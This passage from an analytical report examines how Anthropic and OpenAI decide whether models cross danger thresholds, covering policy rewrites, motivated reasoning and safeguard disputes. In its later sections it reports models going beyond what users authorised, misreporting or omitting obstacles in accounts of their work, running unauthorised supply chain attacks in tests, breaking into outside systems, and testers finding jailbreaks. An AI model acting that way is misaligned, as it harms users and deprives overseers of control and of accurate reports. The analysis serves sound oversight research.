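METR tested Mythos 5 before its release, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. According to the excerpt in Anthropic's card, METR thought the model "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the model did too well for METR to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the model roughly on trend, relying partly on information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. Anthropic correctly described these results as consistent with its own finding, but they would also have been consistent with a somewhat higher level of ability.

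Anthropic also had internal measures of how far AI was accelerating its research, but it kept most of them unpublished for competitive reasons. In June, it said these measures were "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. In July, it repeated the sentence almost word for word in the card for Claude Opus 5, but dropped "well". Without the figures, readers can't tell whether the change reflects new data or just an editor's taste.

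Opus 5 scored 162.1, nominally the highest result yet and the first in its product line above the old trend. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" rather than reading it as further acceleration. It left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation because the model's lead over Mythos 5 was within the margin of error. However, it had included Mythos 5, whose lead over Mythos Preview was also within the margin. Leaving Opus 5 out probably did not help Anthropic's case, because including such a small gain after six weeks would have flattened the recent trend line.

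The section on automated research for Opus 5 contains no new examples of failures and no outside tests. Anthropic considered the model comparable to Mythos 5 in this field, which is a fair reason to do less. It also made the useful prediction that a real jump in research ability would show up as greater use of the model inside the company, and reported that it had not seen one. The main reason for the finding was that the model did "not seem close" to replacing the staff. By then, Anthropic had used this phrase for three models in under four months without saying what "close" meant, so a reader of all three cards could not tell whether the gap was shrinking.

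In September, Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5.1 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, to be "well below" its human researchers and engineers, and said that their effect on the pace of its research was in line with current trends. METR had tested the model again, with results that Anthropic called consistent, and Anthropic had added a measure named CoBench to its internal ones. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", so it can revise a judgment in an unwelcome direction. But it did so after specific incidents in its cybersecurity tests, and AI's share of research might grow gradually without ever producing an incident that forces Anthropic to reconsider.

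## Anthropic's 2026 policy change and the incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Anthropic's safety policy was only a few weeks old when the company judged Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's promise to pause if it lacked the safeguards that a dangerous model required. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the promise had created pressure to find that models were below the thresholds. If he is right, strict commitments can encourage motivated reasoning, and making them stricter could make threshold decisions less honest.

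### The old rule

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the burden of proof lay on a finding of "below". Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, and if it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed. The model then needed stronger safeguards, and the policy set out what would happen if they were not ready:

- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking some answers or moving the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an isolated network.
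- If no such measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one instead. If the problem was security against theft, it would delete the weights.
- Anthropic would not train any model of equal or greater ability until the required security was in place.

Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete its weights. But it had written these steps for ASL-3, a level of safeguards it could build. It had barely defined the next level, ASL-4. It expected to need ASL-4 for a model that crossed CBRN-4, the threshold for helping a state weapons programme. The AI R&D-5 threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, required at least enough security to stop a foreign state from stealing the model. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed either threshold, it would have needed safeguards that did not exist. AI R&D-4, the subject of the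 staff survey on Opus 4.6, required much less.

The old policy also had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, traces its history. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic later broadened it, so that the company might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

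### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic now keeps two lists. One describes what the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. The other is a fairly modest list of what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do. For chemical and biological weapons, for example, it promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones. According to Williams and Freund, the company did not weaken any safeguard already in place, but security against theft by states now appears only in the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also no longer commits to the written safety case that AI R&D-4 would have required, and it has replaced that threshold with a harder one.

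Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the company is going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals, and Anthropic publicly grades itself on them.

Anthropic (2026), in its published history of the policy, clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But in most circumstances, a finding that a model is above the threshold no longer obliges it to pause.

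### How a costly verdict could bias the finding

The case against the old rule has four premises:

1. A finding of "above" at the higher thresholds would be extremely costly for the company.
2. Near a threshold, the evidence is ambiguous enough to support either finding.
3. The company that would bear the cost also makes the finding.
4. The people who make it doubt that bearing the cost would do much good.

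The people judging whether a model has crossed a threshold will therefore be drawn towards concluding that it hasn't, even if they are trying to be honest. Fear of causing a disaster would pull them the other way if they were confident that a pause would help. But someone who thinks a pause would merely hand the lead to a less careful rival has little reason to hope for a finding that requires one.

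Anthropic, GovAI's researchers and Karnofsky support different parts of this argument. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 supports the premises about cost and ambiguity. In it, Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls the strongest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic also describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where quick tests no longer settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and longer studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. But Anthropic does not argue that any of this biased its findings. It says that it applied the safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure, and that it rewrote the policy because some safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

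Williams and Freund describe a perverse incentive for Anthropic not to declare that a higher threshold had been crossed, because crossing it would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Withholding the declaration could mislead people about the danger. They present this incentive as one of Anthropic's justifications for the policy change, but it is clearest in Karnofsky's own account.

Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without a pause, possibly lasting years, or a slowdown nearly as severe. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company, with little public benefit that he could see. He felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track,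 but he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

This testimony is first-hand and awkward for his employer, but it also supported a change he had been seeking for a year. His belief that the calls were reasonable is weaker evidence than his report of the pressure, because the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment also noticed some bias in themselves but greatly underestimated it. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that the original approach "has distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics". Neither man identified a finding that was wrong.

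Anthropic's record only partly fits the argument. It applied ASL-3 safeguards to models it could not show were below the threshold, and it says their cost was reasonable. The argument predicts this when the burden of finding a model "above" is manageable. But that burden would also have been small for Opus 4.6 on AI R&D-4, and Anthropic still found the model below the threshold, relying on a poor survey. CBRN-4 is a better place to look for this kind of bias, because the evidence on Opus 4.6 was unclear and a finding of "above" could have meant a pause. Nobody has shown that Anthropic was wrong to place the model below either threshold.

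### "Above means pause" and "above means publish a report"

A small example shows how the cost of a verdict and the ambiguity of the evidence work together. Suppose that wanting a verdict lowers people's estimate of the danger by one percentage point for every two weeks of delay that the verdict would save. Suppose too that they can't lower it further than the evidence plausibly allows. Then:

fall in the estimate = the smaller of the pull of the cost and the room in the evidence

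As in the earlier example, a fair reading gives a 15% probability that the model is above the threshold, and the company must treat any probability over 10% as "above". All the figures are invented.

| | "Above" means publish a report | "Above" means pause |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 2 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Pull of the cost | 1 point | 13 points |
| Room in the evidence | 7 points | 7 points |
| Probability believed | 14% | 8% |
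| Finding | Above | Below |

The same people with the same evidence reach the honest verdict when declaring a threshold crossed requires only a report, but the convenient one when it requires a six-month pause. Better tests would also solve the problem. If they left only three percentage points of room for judgment, the estimate could fall no lower than 12%, and even a company facing a pause would have to find the model above the threshold. Another solution is to give the decision to someone who doesn't bear the consequences. Anthropic mainly chose to make the consequences smaller.

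Under the report rule, however, an honest finding prevents harm only if the company, its customers or a government acts on it. Suppose that ten models are dangerous. Under the pause rule, a biased company admits that four are dangerous and pauses them. Under the report rule, it admits that nine are. If only three of those nine reports lead to action, the report rule produces more honest findings but less safety. With these figures, at least four of the nine reports (about 44%) must lead to action for the report rule to do as well as the pause rule.

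This assumes that the company would keep its promise to pause. Karnofsky doubted that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. A promise that won't be kept offers no protection, but it still tempts people to avoid triggering it. However, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. This is well short of the years of delay Karnofsky had in mind, but it suggests that companies will accept at least some.

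In February 2026, Anthropic changed both the research threshold and the consequences of declaring it crossed. Comparing its findings before and after the change therefore can't show whether lighter consequences made it more willing to declare the threshold crossed. Even if only the consequences had changed, the comparison couldn't distinguish motivated reasoning from a deliberate weighing of consequences.

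### Looser rules and more discretion

Many people draw the opposite lesson from the same worry about bias. They expect AI companies to do the wrong thing when it matters, and want commitments to be as tight as possible because vague ones leave more room for motivated reasoning. Karnofsky agreed with this up to a point.

Version 3.0 of the policy weakens the incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, but it leaves more room for motivated reasoning at a later step. Anthropic must now explain why a model's benefits to the world justify its risks, a claim that is much harder to test than whether the model can do a particular job. People could admit that a model is above a threshold and then persuade themselves that releasing it is for the best.

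Anthropic can also adjust the thresholds. In July 2026, it decided that the automated-research threshold would not count as crossed if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration rather than steady progress. This reason is sensible, but the change also makes Anthropic less likely to find that the threshold has been crossed.

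Karnofsky replied that AI changes too fast for anyone to know in advance which rules will be good ones. A rigid rule can keep a company's staff on work that is no longer the best use of their time, tempt people to follow its wording and ignore its purpose, and turn colleagues against safety rules in general. For example, Anthropic's old policy led to a lot of work on a few measures against the theft of model weights, and he worried that the company had neglected more ordinary security as a result.

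Anthropic's history of the policy contains an example closer to threshold decisions. The first version required a round of tests every three months, a safety rule that created the same kind of deadline pressure as a product launch. Anthropic once finished three days late and said the extra time had improved its elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

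These examples are good reasons not to fix test schedules or security methods years in advance, but weaker reasons to drop a promise about outcomes, such as not releasing a dangerous model without adequate protection. However, Anthropic had tied that promise to specific levels of protection, and it no longer thought it could reach the levels required at the higher thresholds in time.

The discretion would matter less if outsiders checked how Anthropic used it. Williams and Freund object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is effectively grading "its own homework". Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has also been able to request a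 review.

Karnofsky said Anthropic wanted regular reviews sooner, and METR's review of the February Risk Report was a pilot. But he thought it was hard to find reviewers without a conflict of interest. Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them.

### The charge that Anthropic dropped its promise when it began to matter

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on. He thinks admitting this was better than breaking them silently later, but that people should still trust the company less. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, but he considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing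 critic of AI companies, wrote that when they promise to do something safe and expensive later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due".

The timing partly supports this charge. Anthropic kept the promise while its models were well below the higher thresholds, and dropped it when its leaders expected the models to reach them soon. But it had not declared any model above them, and the change was not a sudden response to a particular result. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Karnofsky argued that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies.

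The argument about costly verdicts also applies to the policy rewrite. Keeping the promise might have been very expensive, nobody knows whether a pause by one company would make the world safer, and Anthropic was the judge. Under those conditions, people would be inclined to conclude that the promise had been a mistake. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". He may be right, even though that conclusion is convenient for Anthropic. Williams and Freund, who don't work for Anthropic, largely accept the company's reasoning about competition.

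They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise and explain why. A fourth option was to keep a binding rule and let an outside body decide when a model had crossed the threshold, but Karnofsky's difficulty in finding reviewers suggests that no such body was ready.

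METR's Chris Painter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, welcomed the emphasis on public risk reporting but was concerned about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. A rule that attaches a drastic consequence to a threshold tempts people to deny that a model has crossed it. Without such a rule, they may be less tempted to deny it but also have less reason to stop.

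### Clauses about competitors

Both Anthropic and OpenAI let their safeguards depend partly on what rivals do. The table lists the conditions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic's old escape clause, and OpenAI's clause of April 2025. Version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July. For Anthropic, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the automated-research threshold.

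| Policy | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, old escape clause | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, now | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will | It must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
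| Anthropic, now | It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | It must match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic, now | It has strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, available at similar or lower cost | It must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
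| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless, but now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

Under the old policy, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards when it was unsure whether a model's abilities were above a threshold, but under the new conditions it does not have to delay when it is unsure about its rivals. Such doubt will be common, because companies keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. Karnofsky said he saw little benefit or harm in these commitments as written.

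The condition about a lead therefore preserves some of the incentive that Karnofsky wanted to remove. If Anthropic is ahead and finds that its model has crossed the automated-research threshold, it may still have to delay. It can avoid the delay by finding that the model is below the threshold or by deciding that a rival is close behind. Anthropic makes both judgments itself, from ambiguous evidence, and people who want to release a model may give too much weight to a rival's vague announcement.

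OpenAI's clause creates a temptation to conclude that a rival has been careless and that relaxing safeguards partway to the rival's level would do no harm. Because the clause concerns safeguards, it does not directly tempt anyone to find a model below a threshold. It forbids a meaningful increase in overall risk, but once one dangerous model is on the market, a second may add little danger. Several developers could each claim in turn to meet this condition while the total risk grew. The clause also requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, but this minimum falls whenever the rival's safeguards weaken. The credit rating agencies had no such clause, and S&P still adjusted its ratings towards a more lenient competitor's model.

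Anthropic, like OpenAI, must disclose some of its reasoning. If its decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, which has to describe what the company knows about those rivals. OpenAI's clause may change when the company finishes rewriting its framework.

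## Cases in which developers declared a threshold reached or held a model back

On four occasions between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI classified one of its models at a higher level of danger than any of its earlier models. In the same period, OpenAI cancelled the launch of another model because of how it behaved in tests. In three of the four classifications, the company said it lacked proof that the model was that dangerous but would apply the stronger safeguards anyway. These decisions are evidence against a general bias towards judging models to be below a threshold, since a company that always let commercial pressure decide would never find its own model above one. The strength of this evidence depends on what each decision cost the company and how clear the test results were.

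### How the biology findings changed in 2025

Until the spring of 2025, the leading developers all said that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, examined their published reasons in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" threshold for helping novices create known biological threats, although it described its models as "on the cusp" of reaching it. o3 scored close to the maximum on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these scores left o3 below the threshold. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores.

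Stein-Perlman also thought that poor elicitation was making models look weaker than they were. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. A Google DeepMind model's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 once the company allowed it several attempts. Stein-Perlman admitted that he had picked these examples because outsiders can't see most of the companies' elicitation. He still believed that Meta's model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, and that only the company's argument was wrong.

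Within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. Anthropic was first, with Claude Opus 4 in May, writing that it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 safeguards but would apply them as a precaution. It called this a proactive choice, but it had little alternative, because its policy put the burden of proof on showing that a model was below the threshold.

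The safeguards included automated classifiers that block help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions. It had started this work when its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need ASL-3, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It could also remove the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic still concluded that Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same generation, was below the threshold, and Stein-Perlman complained that it did not explain how it knew.

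OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included training the model to refuse suspicious requests and sending flagged ones to experts for review. OpenAI does not seem to have reported any delay to the launch.

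OpenAI's standard of proof had changed since it released o3 in April. In July, it treated its new agent as above the threshold because it could not be sure that the agent was below. It is hard to see how o3 could have been rated below the threshold by that standard, since its published scores did not rule the ability out. The agent may have been more dangerous than o3, but OpenAI justified the agent's rating by its own uncertainty, which must have applied to o3 too.

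The timing fits two explanations. OpenAI had outlined its stronger biological safeguards in June, so it may have found the danger easier to admit once those safeguards were nearly ready. Or it may have seen the threshold coming and prepared in time, which is how a safety policy should work. If evaluators who did not know the model's name rated o3's April results by the standard OpenAI used in July, their ratings would help distinguish these explanations.

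### "High" and "Critical" ratings for hacking

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity. A model at that level could remove the main obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests that a model must pass before the company will consider it "High". Every earlier model had failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor on two of the tests, but on the third it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from its predecessor's 8.

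OpenAI decided that it could not rule out the dangerous ability and applied the safeguards, although it had good grounds for rating the model below "High". It regarded the three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating, because they involved simplified targets without realistic defences. The model had also failed the hardest simulations of evading defences, and it solved none of a separate set of realistic multi-stage attacks from Irregular, an outside security company.

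In the same month, Anthropic's tests could similarly no longer rule out the AI R&D-4 threshold for Claude Opus 4.6, but the company still judged the model to be below it. OpenAI's decision shows that a company can treat the loss of such tests as a reason for caution, even when it has arguments for the more convenient verdict.

The rating cost OpenAI little in sales. Its monitors sent high-risk requests to an older model, but OpenAI predicted in *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, that this would affect "a very small portion of traffic". Logged-in customers got the advanced hacking abilities by default, though heavy users had to verify their identity. When OpenAI placed an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below "High", it had already predicted in the system card that models would cross the threshold in the near future.

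The "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra was much more expensive. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Eleven days later, a significant amount of that work was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

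By 1 September, Astra had built a chain of exploits that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to take full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declares that the model meets the "Critical" threshold and that its safeguards are good enough for release. The rollout began two days later. OpenAI at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, and it warned other customers that its monitors might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

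### GPT-6.1 Astra and alignment tests

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The problem was alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI had not found that the model crossed another capability threshold. Unlike a threshold decision, which concerns what a model can do, an alignment test measures what it tends to do when it has the chance.

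OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the company did not name. The model was more capable on complex tasks but more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised, and it did not always report accurately what it had done (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

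OpenAI gave up a launch in the middle of a close race with Anthropic, and announced the decision a day before its own developer conference. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). The commercial loss was therefore a delay of several weeks to an upgrade, and customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

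This case is still weak evidence about threshold decisions, because commercial interest and safety partly coincided. Businesses do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, but a customer loses nothing if a model could also help somebody else build a weapon. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after its agents broke into outside systems that summer, so another incident would have been unusually damaging.

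Alignment tests also leave plenty of room for discretion. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried it in simulated cybersecurity work. The model carried out an unauthorised software supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*). These tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have detected that they were simulations. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and called it its most aligned model, partly because it never attacked off-limits targets in one of the company's own tests.

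The successor's results don't make OpenAI's passing mark any clearer. In a system card passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, but outsiders can't check without GPT-6.1's scores and the passing mark. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review such determinations.

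### Three explanations for findings of "above"

The inconvenient findings could mean that commercial pressure has little effect on threshold decisions. Or it could affect them only when the evidence is ambiguous and a finding of "above" is expensive, as the costly-verdict argument about Anthropic's old policy suggests. A danger rating could also advertise a model as powerful, so the pressure may sometimes favour "above". The table compares the inconvenient findings with some convenient ones, and its entries for evidence and cost are rough judgments.

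| Decision | Evidence | Cost of "above" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology, May 2025 | Unclear | Low | Treated as above |
| ChatGPT agent, biology, July 2025 | Unclear | Probably low | Treated as above |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, "High" cyber, February 2026 | Unclear | Low | Treated as above |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI R&D-4, February 2026 | Unclear | Low | Below |
| Claude Opus 4.6, CBRN-4, February 2026 | Unclear | High | Below |
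| GPT-5.6 Sol, "Critical" cyber, July 2026 | Disputed | High | Stayed at "High" |
| GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" cyber, 7 August 2026 | Unclear | High | Not ruled out, some work paused |
| GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" cyber, 1 September 2026 | Strong | Lower than in August | Above |

Most of the table fits the second explanation. Three of the four unclear cases with a low cost ended in "above", and OpenAI made its definite finding on Astra when the evidence was strong and the safeguards were ready. But eight decisions chosen for their prominence can't establish a pattern. The cost also depends partly on what the company expects to find. OpenAI built its cybersecurity safeguards because it thought a model would soon need them, so the low cost may have resulted from an honest forecast.

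OpenAI's decision about Astra on 7 August is the best evidence that the commercial pressure is weak. OpenAI acted on preliminary results despite the high cost, and told the public within a day, when it could have asked for more tests. But finding Astra below the threshold would also have been risky. Two weeks earlier, experts had publicly asked why OpenAI had not declared the models that broke into another company, Hugging Face, to be "Critical". If Astra had done something similar after being found below the threshold, the damage to OpenAI would have been far worse. The decision therefore shows that a company can reach an inconvenient verdict when the alternative looks dangerous to the company itself, which is not the case before an ordinary launch.

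Some evidence supports the advertising explanation. Sam Altman announced GPT-5.3-Codex's "High" rating on social media, Fortune (2026) reported, and on the launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI boasts of a perfect score on an exploit-writing test. A cautious rating can also earn respect. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent as an example for the industry. Expensive safeguards may even bring an advantage, because smaller competitors could find them harder to afford if a state made them compulsory, as the head of an AI control company told Fortune (2026).

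But a company can advertise a high test score without accepting the duties that come with a rating. Customers can't buy most of the dangerous ability either, because safeguards block it. If advertising were the main motive, the first such ratings would probably have been for programming or research, which customers pay for, rather than biological weapons. Advertising is a more plausible motive for ratings in AI self-improvement, where OpenAI's "High" threshold is the ability of a strong mid-career research engineer. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at that level. Mowshowitz praised the company for "admitting this rather than dodging", but OpenAI was also telling customers that the product could do an engineer's work.

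The rating does not conflict with Anthropic's findings of "below", because Anthropic's automated-research threshold is much higher. But if a rating can help sales, a finding of "above" could still be biased.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards

After a company finds that a model is above a threshold, it must still decide what its rules require. Shortly before Claude Opus 4 had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it did not require protection against employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the model's weights. This may have been a realistic correction, but it also reduced the security required when a model is found to be above the threshold.

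The dispute at OpenAI concerned the company's own use of its model. Its framework lists several protections for a "High" cybersecurity rating, including safeguards against misalignment when staff use the model on a large scale, in case it deceives them, hides its abilities or sabotages their research. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and had therefore broken a California law, SB 53. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties that can reach millions of dollars.

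OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when dangerous hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had written in the system card that it "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it would clarify its intended meaning. A spokesperson said that indirect tests and expert judgment, including the Safety Advisory Group's, had found no such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

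OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale, because a model would need more than hacking skill to sabotage its developer. It would also need the inclination, and it would have to carry out a long plan unnoticed. OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months and thought the results suggested a low risk of misalignment, though it conceded that the monitoring could not stop harm as it happened.

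Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, did not find the framework ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. OpenAI had time to do so, because Stein-Perlman had already called the trigger for the misalignment safeguards ambiguous in *ChatGPT Agent*, a July 2025 post. Stein-Perlman also pointed out there that OpenAI did not seem to measure autonomy, and seven months later OpenAI still had no robust test for it.

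The system card also contains evidence against the finding on autonomy. In the section on hacking, OpenAI describes the model's performance as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still producing new results after tens of hours on difficult security tasks. These tasks may demand less autonomy than a secret campaign inside a company, so OpenAI could still have been right that the model lacked the necessary autonomy. But OpenAI placed the burden of proof differently on the two questions. It treated the model as "High" on hacking because it could not rule the ability out, but went without the safeguards on autonomy because it did not "yet have evidence" of the ability. In the earlier example, a 15% probability would justify a finding of "above" under the rule used for hacking but not under the one used for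 autonomy.

The less cautious rule applied to the safeguard that was probably more burdensome for OpenAI. Customer protections affected a small share of traffic, whereas stricter controls on internal use could slow OpenAI's own research, as they did in August. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would a drafting mistake that OpenAI discovered late. Drafts of the framework from before the release might show which reading its writers intended. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

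The argument about autonomy became harder to sustain in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model reportedly worked independently for days while breaking into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI declined to answer specific questions until it had finished its review. It later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, so the models had evidently been running inside the company without equivalent protection. Testers often have to switch off such protections to test for dangerous abilities, and these models were newer than the one disputed in February. The incident doesn't prove that OpenAI had broken its rules in February, but it made the danger those rules addressed much less hypothetical.

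Johnston acknowledged that the "Critical" threshold was also vague. It refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a "Critical" model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was "Critical", it paused part of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. OpenAI may have met the requirement by specifying those controls quickly, but it again made that judgment itself.

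OpenAI also judges whether the safeguards it applies are good enough. For GPT-5.3-Codex, hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get around a model's safeguards, and found six complete ones. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the testers' discoveries did not require delaying the launch, because other layers of protection would remain and it could fix the weaknesses afterwards. The Safety Advisory Group relied on an internal report to conclude that the remaining risk was sufficiently low. OpenAI published only a summary of that report.

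## Two reforms that changed experts' verdicts: pollution audits and clinical trials

Outside auditors are a common remedy when companies judge themselves, but they may help little if the company chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Changing how the auditors were assigned and paid removed about four-fifths of the false reports. In medicine, far fewer large heart-disease trials found a benefit once researchers had to name their main outcome in advance, which, like the Gujarat reform, didn't depend on asking experts to be impartial.

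### Auditors whom the factories paid

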